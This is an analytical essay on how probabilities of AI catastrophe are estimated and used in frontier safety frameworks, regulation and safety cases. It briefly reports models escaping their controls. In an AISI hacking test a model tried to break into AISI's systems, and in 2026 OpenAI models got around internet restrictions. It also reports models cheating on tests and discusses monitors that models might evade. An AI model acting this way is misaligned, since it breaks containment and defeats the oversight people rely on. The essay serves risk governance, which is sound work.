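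Developers can avoid some of these problems by watching for failures in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this monitoring alongside fixed tests and simulated deployment. But monitors miss failures too, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. When AISI measured how often models cheated, it checked its monitor against known examples and treated the resulting rates as lower bounds.

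### From a failure to a catastrophe

AISI also describes a serious failure during a hacking test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to complete. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI found no damage or leaked information.

Several more things have to go wrong before a failure becomes a catastrophe. If a model gives someone forbidden instructions for a weapon, for example, mass deaths would follow only if:

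- the instructions are correct and add something that the person couldn't easily find elsewhere;
- the person wants to kill many people, and isn't just curious or testing the model;
- the person has the skill, money and materials to follow the instructions;
- suppliers, the police and other safeguards fail to stop the attack;
- the attack works on a large scale.

The steps are different for a model that acts on its own. It would need access to something dangerous, its actions would have to get past any monitoring, and people would have to fail to stop it or undo the damage in time.

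Researchers can measure a model's failure rate by running the model, but most of the steps between a failure and a catastrophe depend on people and institutions that nobody can rerun. Suppose a model receives a million queries a day and fails on exactly 1 in 10,000 of them, or 36,500 times a year. If one failure in 3.65 million leads to a catastrophe, the annual risk is about 1%. If one in 365 million does, the risk is about 1 in 10,000. Researchers could know the failure rate exactly and still not know which of these risks is right.

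The calculation also treats every failure as a separate event. Copies of the same model share the same flaws, so one trick or unusual situation could make thousands of them fail at once, just as one leak could disable both of the dam's motors. The experiments don't cover the failures that people fear most, which Wu and Hilton note probably involve long stretches of text or a series of actions in the outside world. Wu and Hilton studied single tokens, and Angell and colleagues studied single replies.

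A failure rate is more useful for comparing two versions of a model. A new safeguard might cut harmful answers from 1% to 1 in 10,000. If the remaining ones are no more dangerous than those it prevents, a catastrophe caused by such answers becomes about 100 times less likely, even if nobody knows how likely it was before. But a safeguard may stop careless users more easily than skilled attackers, and then the risk would fall by less than the failure rate.

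## What probabilities do frontier AI safety frameworks rely on?

AI developers don't know how likely a model's failures are to end in catastrophe when they have to decide whether to release it. Many make this decision under a frontier safety framework, a published policy that names the severe harms the company watches for, the signs that a model might cause them, and the safeguards the company would then add. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

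### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability of a harm of a given size. For example, a company might accept no more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill over 1,000 people. Under a capability threshold, the company commits to adding safeguards once its model reaches a given level of ability, such as being able to guide a science undergraduate through making a chemical weapon.

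The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes risk thresholds as the most direct link between a model's risks and its effects on society. A model's capabilities are only a proxy for risk, because the harm also depends on who uses the model and what obstacles they face. But the Forum considers risk thresholds very hard to apply to AI. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable chance of disaster per flight hour because they have long records and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such records, their models may fail in new ways, and the damage depends on how people and institutions respond. Setting a threshold also requires deciding how much risk the benefits are worth, and the Forum thinks developers should not decide that alone.

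Most frameworks use capability thresholds because developers can test a capability much more easily than they can estimate a risk. These thresholds still imply a judgement about probability. A company that adds safeguards when a model can help undergraduates, but not when it can only help experts, has decided that the risk from helping experts is acceptable. Without a number, outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks that risk is 1% or 1 in 10,000.

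A company must make this judgement again after a model crosses the threshold, when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes two baselines for this decision. The company can compare the risk with a fixed standard, such as the world of 2023, or consider only how much its model adds to existing risk. The Forum warns that the second method allows "risk creep". If each new model raised the existing risk by only a tenth, 48 models in a row would turn a 1-in-10,000 risk into a risk of about 1%.

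### How five developers describe acceptable risk

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends that every leading developer make a "strong argument" that its models are safe. For models with access to sensitive systems, the argument should show that they won't carry out sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Anthropic doesn't define "substantially", so an increase from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 might qualify, as might one from 10% to 20%. The policy's numbers measure capability. For example, one threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at no more than five times the cost.

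The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches either one, OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines some of its "critical capability levels" by whether a model would add to the expected harm on a severe scale. Applying this definition requires at least a rough probability, but the framework gives no figure.

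Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* sorts models into "moderate or lower", "high" and "critical" risk. A model is high-risk if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe. A model can count as critical if it would introduce new catastrophic risks that Meta can't contain and whose likelihood Meta can't estimate or bound. This rule is sensible, because otherwise a company could treat the lack of an estimate as evidence of safety.

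**xAI.** In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each major risk, add a safety margin, and release a model only if the risks are "acceptable". The framework doesn't give the probability, the margin or the acceptable level.

| Developer and version | Basis for the decision | Numbers or words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability thresholds and arguments for safety | "Strong argument" |
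| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability thresholds | "Sufficiently minimize" |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Capability thresholds | "Expected harm", without a figure |
| Meta, version 2 | Contribution to specific disasters | "Moderate", "high", "critical" |
| xAI, December 2025 (replaced) | Measured rates on tests | Fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries answered |
| xAI, June 2026 | Estimated risk with a safety margin | "Acceptable" |

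No developer in the table defines its thresholds by a numerical probability of catastrophe, and two have dropped other kinds of numbers. Until October 2024, Anthropic aimed to test models early enough to leave a sixfold margin of further training before they became dangerous. Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy's web page that it dropped the figure because its techniques couldn't support confident predictions of the margin, but that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. xAI removed its 1-in-20 limit in June 2026.

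### Why 1 in 20 was not a limit on catastrophic risk

In the earlier framework, xAI (2025) described a set of harmless and restricted biology and chemistry queries it had built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. xAI would release a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted queries.

xAI's limit is a failure rate on a test, and many more things have to happen before a failure leads to mass deaths. The limit could be much too strict or much too loose, depending on what the answers contain and who receives them. It was the same for weak and expert models, but a weak model that answers every restricted query with useless instructions may be safer than an expert model that answers 1 in 20.

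A determined person can also reword a request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1-in-20 chance of getting an answer, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of success, and 59 would give a 95% chance. The attempts would not be independent, because a model may refuse some requests however people word them and answer others every time. But a low average success rate doesn't protect much against someone who can search for the attempts that work.

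xAI had a second numerical limit, which makes the difference between a test score and a catastrophe more obvious. To manage the risk of losing control of a model, it required a dishonesty rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. Nobody would conclude that xAI accepted a 49% chance of losing control.

Still, when xAI removed these limits, it made its framework harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with the restricted queries and access to the model could have checked the 1-in-20 rate in an afternoon, but outsiders can't check whether a risk is "acceptable" unless xAI defines the word.

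### What Anthropic's "low" rating means

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and rated its risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged the risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", so the risk had risen, but not by enough to change the rating. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card (a document about a model's tests and risks) for Mythos 5, because the summary had described the risk as "low" and a later section as "very low".

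Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August after recent cybersecurity incidents, but was not slowing development broadly. In September, Anthropic said the change reflected greater uncertainty after those incidents. It kept the "low" rating in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, and then for Mythos 5.2.

Greater uncertainty is a good reason to raise a risk estimate, because a small chance that the safety analysis is wrong can account for most of the risk. But readers told only that the risk went from "very low" to "low" can't tell whether it rose by 20%, fivefold or a hundredfold.

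Anthropic supports the rating with a chain of claims in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. Another is that people or safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment.

Two careful readers could interpret these words very differently. The table assumes that such misalignment would cause a catastrophe unless something stopped it.

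| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| "Very unlikely" to exist | 2.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| "Somewhat likely" to be stopped | 60% | 80% |
| Resulting risk of catastrophe | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |

Both might call their answer "low". The words allow the same hundredfold range as the bottom band of an official word scale, and the policy has no scale that defines them. It also gives no period for the rating, so "low" could refer to a year or to the whole time Anthropic uses the model.

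The rating is higher than the "very low" that earlier models received, so Anthropic would have to explain a later return to "very low". Its policy also requires it to publish its reasoning, explain why the benefits justify the risk, either keep the safeguards it describes or report the changes, and publish a new risk report every three to six months.

But the change from "very low" to "low" doesn't automatically trigger a pause or a new safeguard. The chief executive and one other officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. The policy attaches a specific consequence to "high" risk across the industry, but not to high risk from a single model. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high industry-wide risk, and goes ahead mainly because its own share is small, its board and an independent trust must also approve the report.

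The rating would also be hard to prove wrong. A few years without a catastrophe would be very weak evidence either way, and if one happened, Anthropic could reply that "low" never meant impossible.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees that the risk is low but objects to the method. He complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes an intuitive judgement, though he thinks the resulting decisions are mostly good. On biological weapons, he asks what score would have been high enough to cross the next threshold.

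Numerical thresholds don't necessarily prevent such disputes. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz objects, citing a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. But the policy compares the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If research would otherwise have slowed down, AI could make it twice as fast as it would have been and still not meet the threshold.

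Independent graders can't check the accuracy of these ratings either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, because OpenAI runs a wider range of tests and works with more varied outside testers. Those are good practices, but they don't show which company's estimates are most accurate.

### What the law requires

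The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, companies promise to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk, including risks from biological weapons and loss of control. The estimate can be a range of percentages, but it can also be a table of likelihood and impact or a score such as "moderate" or "critical".

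Companies that sign the Code must also divide each risk into tiers and allow a safety margin. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, and may add estimates of risk. xAI follows the Code's wording closely, which explains how it can promise to estimate probabilities in a framework that contains none.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law, as xAI quotes it, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

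This definition sets a threshold for the size of the harm but not for its probability. A developer could argue that a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 51 people is too small to be "material", since the expected number of deaths is about 0.005. The same chance of killing a million people would mean 100 expected deaths. The law uses the same word for both and leaves developers, and eventually courts, to interpret it.

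New York's legislature passed a stricter rule in June 2025. That version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but it didn't specify what probability was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

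Definitions of catastrophe also differ. Anthropic uses the term for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilization of global systems, and addresses California's definition in a separate document. So a 1% risk of catastrophe under California's definition could be consistent with a 1-in-10,000 risk under Anthropic's.

### Proposals for explicit numbers

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, propose that companies use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a cyberattack causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which capabilities could create that much risk, and use those capability thresholds for its everyday decisions. Koessler and colleagues don't think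 that current estimates of AI risk are reliable enough to decide releases directly. They also argue that regulators should ultimately set the limits, because regulators have more legitimacy than companies.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Campos and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, adds a requirement for safeguards. A company would translate its acceptable level of risk into pairs of measurable thresholds, one for how dangerous the model is and one for how well the safeguards work. Whenever a model reached a danger threshold, its safeguards would have to meet the paired safeguard threshold.

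Suppose a company accepts a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its model helps someone kill over 1,000 people. It estimates that a model above a certain score on a virology test would create a 1% risk without safeguards. If the risk is proportional to the share of dangerous requests that the model answers, the safeguards must block 99% of them. If the model instead answered 1 in 20, the limit xAI uses, the risk would be 1 in 2,000.

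This makes the company's reasoning much easier to criticise, because a biologist could dispute the 1% and a security tester could dispute the 99%. But the safeguard requirement depends on the first estimate being right. If the risk without safeguards is really 10%, blocking 99% of requests leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000, even though the company has met its own standard.

Advocates of risk thresholds often point to aviation and nuclear power. American regulators expect any single type of failure that would destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from experience:

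- Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours.
- About a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems, or one per ten million hours.
- Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures of this kind, so each could have a probability of one in a billion.

The American nuclear regulator uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for core damage, and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radiation. With about 95 reactors, the first figure would allow roughly one damaged core per century nationwide. The benchmarks are separate because the containment building can hold back most of the radiation, as it did at Three Mile Island.

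AI developers can't copy these limits directly. If people used a model for a billion hours a year, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per hour would mean an average of one catastrophe a year. The aviation limit also applies to accidents that kill at most a few hundred people.

An AI developer could make its risk limits easier to check by setting them on intermediate steps toward a disaster, as with core damage in the nuclear benchmark. For example, it could set a limit on the probability that someone steals a model or finds a reliable way around its safeguards. Those events are likelier than catastrophes, so evidence about them would build up faster.

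### Estimates of AI-enabled epidemics and cyberattacks

To use a risk threshold, a company needs an estimate to compare with it. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual chance that people cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The respondents also estimated how that chance would change if AI models reached certain abilities. The table shows the experts' median answers.

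| Situation | Annual risk | As "1 in X" | Expected deaths per year, if each epidemic kills 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 1 in 330 | 300 |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 1 in 67 | 1,500 |
| The same, with strong safeguards on AI and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 1 in 250 | 400 |

The study is useful because it connects a catastrophe to something researchers can measure. Most of the experts were wrong by at least five years on the part of the forecast that anyone could check. They expected AI to reach that score on the virology test only after 2030, but a test in April 2025 showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so.

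The experts were imagining a world, probably in the 2030s, in which AI had passed the test, and they may have assumed that other technologies would have advanced too. If so, part of the increase came from those other changes, and the annual risk may not have jumped to 1.5%. But if they thought the ability itself was dangerous, their estimates imply that the risk rose years earlier than they expected.

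Tracking epidemics won't soon show which estimate is right. Even if the risk stayed constant, it would take about 250 years without such an epidemic for the evidence to favour 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. The safeguards in the last row might be worth having anyway. If the experts are right about their relative effect, the safeguards would cut the risk by almost three-quarters, whether it started at 1.5% or 0.015%.

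SaferAI tries to calculate risks from their parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes its nine models of different cyberattacks. Each model splits an attack into steps and includes the number of attackers, how often they try, their chance of success and the damage they cause. Human experts, and language models simulating experts, estimated how each quantity would change as AI scored higher on hacking tests. The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges of estimates to produce a distribution of possible harm instead of a single figure. They found that AI generally increased the risk, though for different reasons in different attacks.

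The distribution can be very wide even when each estimate looks fairly precise. Suppose 100 groups each attempt ten attacks a year, 1% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $5 million. The expected damage is $50 million a year. If the 90% range for each of these four numbers runs from a third of the estimate to three times the estimate, and the errors are independent, the 90% range for the total runs from about $5.6 million to $450 million, an 80-fold difference.

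That range would be even wider if the errors were related, which could happen if all the experts overestimated how much AI helps attackers. Cybercrime is also one of the easier risks to estimate, because companies and police have records of past attacks. A similar model of an AI-enabled pandemic would need the same kinds of numbers for an attack that has never happened.

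## How should a risk threshold be set when estimates may be wrong by a factor of 100?

Suppose a regulator bans any AI model with more than a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. An assessor estimates a new model's risk at exactly 1 in 10,000. The regulator knows such estimates are often badly wrong, but still has to decide whether the model passes.

Suppose also that the error is lognormal. The logarithm of the true risk then follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the assessor's estimate, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The true risk has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of ten of the estimate, and about a 95% chance of being within a factor of 100.

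The true risk is as likely to be above 1 in 10,000 as below it, so the assessor's estimate is the median. The mean is higher, for the same reason that Dana's average estimate of the fire risk in offices came out too high. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(*s*²/2),

where *s* is the standard deviation in natural logarithms. One order of magnitude is ln 10, or about 2.3, so the mean is about 14 times the median.

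| Figure that the regulator compares with the limit | Value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 in 10,000 | Just passes |
| Mean | About 1 in 700 | Fails by a factor of 14 |
| 95% upper bound | About 1 in 230 | Fails by a factor of 44 |

### Choosing between the median, the mean and an upper bound

The mean is the best figure to use as the probability of a catastrophe. If you think a model is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 1% risk of catastrophe this year, your probability of a catastrophe this year is 0.5%. For the government with a million lives at stake, a mean risk of 1 in 700 implies about 1,400 expected deaths, so removing the hazard is better than saving 1,000 lives through roads and hospitals. If the government used the median, it would expect only 100 deaths and would choose the roads and hospitals.

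But the mean depends heavily on the part of the distribution that the assessor knows least about. In this example, the true risk has a 2.3% chance of being above 1%, yet values above 1% account for about three-fifths of the mean. An assessor who could rule out risks above 1% would get a mean of about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 700.

The next table shows the highest estimate that would pass under each rule, for three sizes of error.

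| Standard deviation of the error | Using the median | Using the mean | Using the 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an order of magnitude | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 66,000 |
| One order of magnitude | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 440,000 |
| One and a half orders of magnitude | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 3.9 million | 1 in 2.9 million |

In the last row, the mean is stricter than the upper bound, so an upper bound is not always the most cautious choice. Nobody knows which row describes estimates of AI risk. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasts of extinction from AI were spread about as widely as a standard deviation of 1.7 orders of magnitude would produce. Disagreement between forecasters is not the same as error, but it suggests that assuming one order of magnitude may be optimistic.

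### Safety margins and the burden of proof

The regulator could keep the limit at 1 in 10,000 but require estimates to be well below it. Koessler and colleagues, who proposed combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds, describe a similar system in British nuclear regulation. A plant's yearly risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between those levels, the operator generally has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be grossly disproportionate to their benefits.

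If an AI regulator required an estimated risk of at most 1 in a million, and errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, a model that just passed would have a 2.3% chance of exceeding the real limit of 1 in 10,000. Its mean risk would be about 1 in 70,000.

The size of a margin is also a guess. A hundredfold margin is more than enough in the middle row of the table and too small in the last, and it could keep a useful, safe model off the market. But using no margin is harder to defend, because it treats the estimate as exact. The regulator could reduce the margin as the evidence improves. Under the mean rule, a developer who cut the standard deviation from one order of magnitude to half of one would need a margin of 2 instead of 14, and so would have a reason to pay for better measurements.

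A company that is alone in adopting a wide safety margin may fall behind less careful rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal that all leading developers show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability limits. The proposal leaves open exactly where those limits should be.

A stricter approach is to make the developer prove that the risk is below the limit. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues for considering this for the more dangerous classes of model until better tests exist. It would require larger safety buffers, longer testing and a gradual release, with new evidence of safety at each stage.

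Taken literally, this could ban every advanced model, since it would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on an annual risk down to 1 in 10,000. A gradual release makes the requirement easier to meet. If the risk is proportional to the number of users, releasing a model to 1% of them reduces a 1% annual risk to 1 in 10,000 while the developer gathers evidence. This doesn't help much if the danger is that someone steals the model or that it escapes human control, because one copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

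The developer must also not decide how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a company estimates a risk of 1 in 100,000. If it claims a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, its 95% upper bound is 1 in 15,000 and the model passes, but if it admits to a full order of magnitude, the bound is 1 in 2,300 and the model fails. The regulator could prevent companies from benefiting from overconfidence by setting the standard deviation itself, based on how accurate similar estimates have been.

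### Limits on things that developers can measure

Capability thresholds let a developer act without estimating the risk of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum considers them an effective compromise while risk estimates remain unreliable.

OpenAI, for example, didn't need to know whether the annual risk from its Astra model was 1% or 1 in 10,000 to decide that the model required stronger safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and said it was strengthening its monitoring and security. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

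Deciding how strong the safeguards should be still requires some idea of the risk. Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies tend to ask whether a capability could possibly cause a disaster and neglect how likely that is. As a result, one threshold might allow a 1% risk from cyberattacks while another allows only a 1-in-10,000 risk from biological weapons. They suggest using rough risk estimates to help set the thresholds, alongside expert judgement and engineering principles such as having backups. Kasirzadeh points out that several models could each be safe enough individually but dangerous in combination.

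The regulator could instead set a limit on a measurable step in the chain of events that leads to a disaster. Campos and colleagues, who proposed pairing each danger threshold with a safeguard threshold, give an example. A panel of experts would decide which hacking tasks a model must be able to do before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. If a model passed a test of those tasks and its developer couldn't make its safeguards good enough, the developer would have to pause development.

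However, a limit on one link doesn't remove the uncertainty about the others. Suppose a company keeps the chance that someone steals its model below 2% per year. If one theft in 200 leads to a catastrophe, the annual risk from theft is at most 1 in 10,000. If one in two does, the risk could be as high as 1%. The limit is still useful, because halving the chance of theft halves the risk from theft in both cases, and security experts can test the company's defences without waiting for a catastrophe.

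### What a safety case would need to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

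In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the protections on which such a case could rest. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, lists four of them:

- training the model to behave as its developers intend;
- restricting its access to files, tools and networks;
- blocking dangerous requests and actions;
- monitoring its behaviour so that people can intervene.

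A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before public release.

To see what evidence could support a risk of 1 in 10,000 rather than 1%, suppose a model attempts something catastrophic once a year and each of the four protections independently stops nine attempts in ten. One attempt in 10,000 would get past all four, so the annual risk would be 1 in 10,000. But the risk would be about 1% if the model made 100 attempts a year, or if a shared weakness let 1% of attempts through all four protections.

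OpenAI would therefore need evidence for at least three claims:

- **Each protection stops nine attempts in ten.** This is the easiest claim to check. By the rule of three, 30 simulated attempts without a miss would bring the upper bound on a protection's failure rate down to 10%.
- **The protections don't fail together.** OpenAI would have to test all four at once. It would take 300 simulated attempts without a miss to bring the upper bound on the shared failure rate down to 1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. Automated tests could reach these numbers, but a model that recognises a test might behave differently in a real attempt.
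- **Real attempts are rare.** OpenAI monitors all output from its most advanced models during research and internal use. That gives it a count of the attempts its monitors recognise, but the true number could be higher.

OpenAI's record shows that one protection is not enough. In July 2026 a model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet, and in September another reached an outside chatbot through a network fault. Two such failures in three months are overwhelming evidence that the old restrictions had more than a 1% chance of failing per year. In the September case, monitors noticed the problem within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added more barriers, so this record is weaker evidence about its current restrictions.

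Each extra claim also makes the whole argument harder to trust. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with seven components that all had to be right. Being 95% confident in the conclusion required being 99.3% confident in each component. By the same arithmetic, 99.99% confidence in the conclusion would require each component to have at most about a 1-in-70,000 chance of being wrong. The paper leaves open whether any practical method could provide the confidence that catastrophic harms require.

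Barrett and colleagues note that a different structure might do better, such as several separate arguments for the same claim. If three arguments each had a 5% chance of being wrong, and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong only 1 time in 8,000. The RHIC and Large Hadron Collider analyses benefited from known physics and a long natural record of similar collisions. OpenAI has no such record for a new model. It could plausibly show that a particular safeguard fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tests, but it is far from showing that the annual risk of catastrophe is that low.

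### Who should review the safety case

Barrett and colleagues recommend that people outside a company try to find flaws in its safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. OpenAI's guidelines rely mainly on insiders. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the training run. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

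Individual vetoes are a good idea, since one worried manager can stop a training run. But all the managers work for a company that wants to train the model, and they may share the same false assumptions. OpenAI uses outside testers for its most capable models before release, but testing a model is narrower than reviewing the whole argument for its safety.

Outside reviewers can fail too. Credit-rating agencies were independent of the banks whose mortgage securities they rated, but the banks paid them, and they badly underestimated how likely the securities were to fail together. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the reviewers and giving them access to the evidence the company left out. OpenAI has supported California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

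### Ranking the options

A developer that can't estimate the absolute risk may still be able to rank its options. Suppose two safeguards against the same kind of attack cost the same, and experts think one would stop half of these attacks and the other a tenth. The first is better whether the risk is 1% or 1 in 10,000, because an error in the overall risk changes the estimated benefit of both by the same factor.

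Ranking is a good way to choose between safeguards, but it doesn't help the regulator decide whether even the safest way of releasing a model is safe enough. If "don't release it" is one of the options, it will usually rank first on safety, and the regulator still has to judge whether the benefits of a release are worth the extra risk. The regulator could add a familiar hazard whose risk is close to the limit, such as a dam failure, but experts may be unable to say whether an AI catastrophe is more or less likely than that.

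### Should developers publish numbers?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI extremely dangerous, published a detailed case for putting numbers on risk. The paper, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as they stood in early 2025. None of the frameworks gave the level of remaining risk the company would accept, or a plan for estimating it.

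Collman and colleagues argue that the companies' plans make sense only if the companies are confident they have thought of every important danger and will notice it in time. But a test can miss a model's abilities, and a list of known dangers leaves out the unknown ones. They want each company to publish the risk it is willing to accept, along with its estimates of the total risk, the reliability of its safeguards and the chance that its tests miss something.

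Such estimates would be rough, but Collman and colleagues point out that a 20% chance of disaster has very different implications from a 2% or 0.2% chance. If critics disputed the numbers, that would be "the whole point", because people could then argue about the company's actual assumptions. A company could also include a figure for dangers it hasn't thought of.

This is a strong argument for disclosure, though "unreasonable confidence" doesn't fit every developer. A company could believe the risk is high and still release a model because it expects a less careful rival to release one anyway. Outsiders can't tell this company from an overconfident one unless both publish their estimates.

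No developer seems to have replied directly to the MIRI criticism. OpenAI's closest thing to a reply is its statement that new abilities emerge at each level of AI capability, which makes rigorous safety cases difficult. The Frontier Model Forum sees promise in risk thresholds once robust estimation methods exist. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered an earlier critic by insisting that the company's policy was very clear about when it would pause, but he also thought the policy's safeguards were insufficient to prevent an existential catastrophe. A clear rule for pausing doesn't answer the MIRI criticism, because it can still allow an unacceptable risk.

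The main argument against publishing numbers is that companies benefit from low ones. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants and make it look more plausible than it is. A developer might be honest about each step of a calculation and still choose the most convenient of several reasonable assumptions every time. If it multiplied four figures that were each three times too low, its final estimate would be 81 times too low, almost enough to turn 1% into 1 in 10,000.

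Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step, including some from outside the company, so that nobody can easily steer the final result. Kasirzadeh proposes making developers financially responsible for the accuracy of their risk classifications. That could discourage careless errors, but a company might not survive a catastrophe to pay for it. An underestimate will also usually go unnoticed, because no catastrophe happens.

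NASA's estimates for the Space Shuttle are a good test of both sides' arguments. Its managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 gave a false impression of safety, but because it was a number, Feynman could show that it was absurd. He would have had much less to criticise if they had just called the risk "very low".

So developers should publish numerical estimates as ranges, with the reasoning behind them. In the example at the start of this section, the assessor could report a median of 1 in 10,000, a mean of 1 in 700 and a 90% range from 1 in 440,000 to 1 in 230. A range that wide would show readers that the estimate is imprecise. Developers should also publish forecasts of more likely events, such as the chance that someone gets around their safeguards within a month of release, because outsiders can check how accurate those forecasts were.

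A company has little reason to exaggerate the danger of a model it wants to sell, so a regulator should treat a high estimate from the developer as good grounds for delay, but should not approve a model on the developer's low estimate alone. Koessler and colleagues don't want current estimates to settle decisions. They suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or the regulator, or to run more tests.

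### Decisions that don't depend on the exact risk

Sometimes a regulator can make the right decision without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 per year, both figures are too high. Both are well within the limit that Campos and colleagues give as an example, a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

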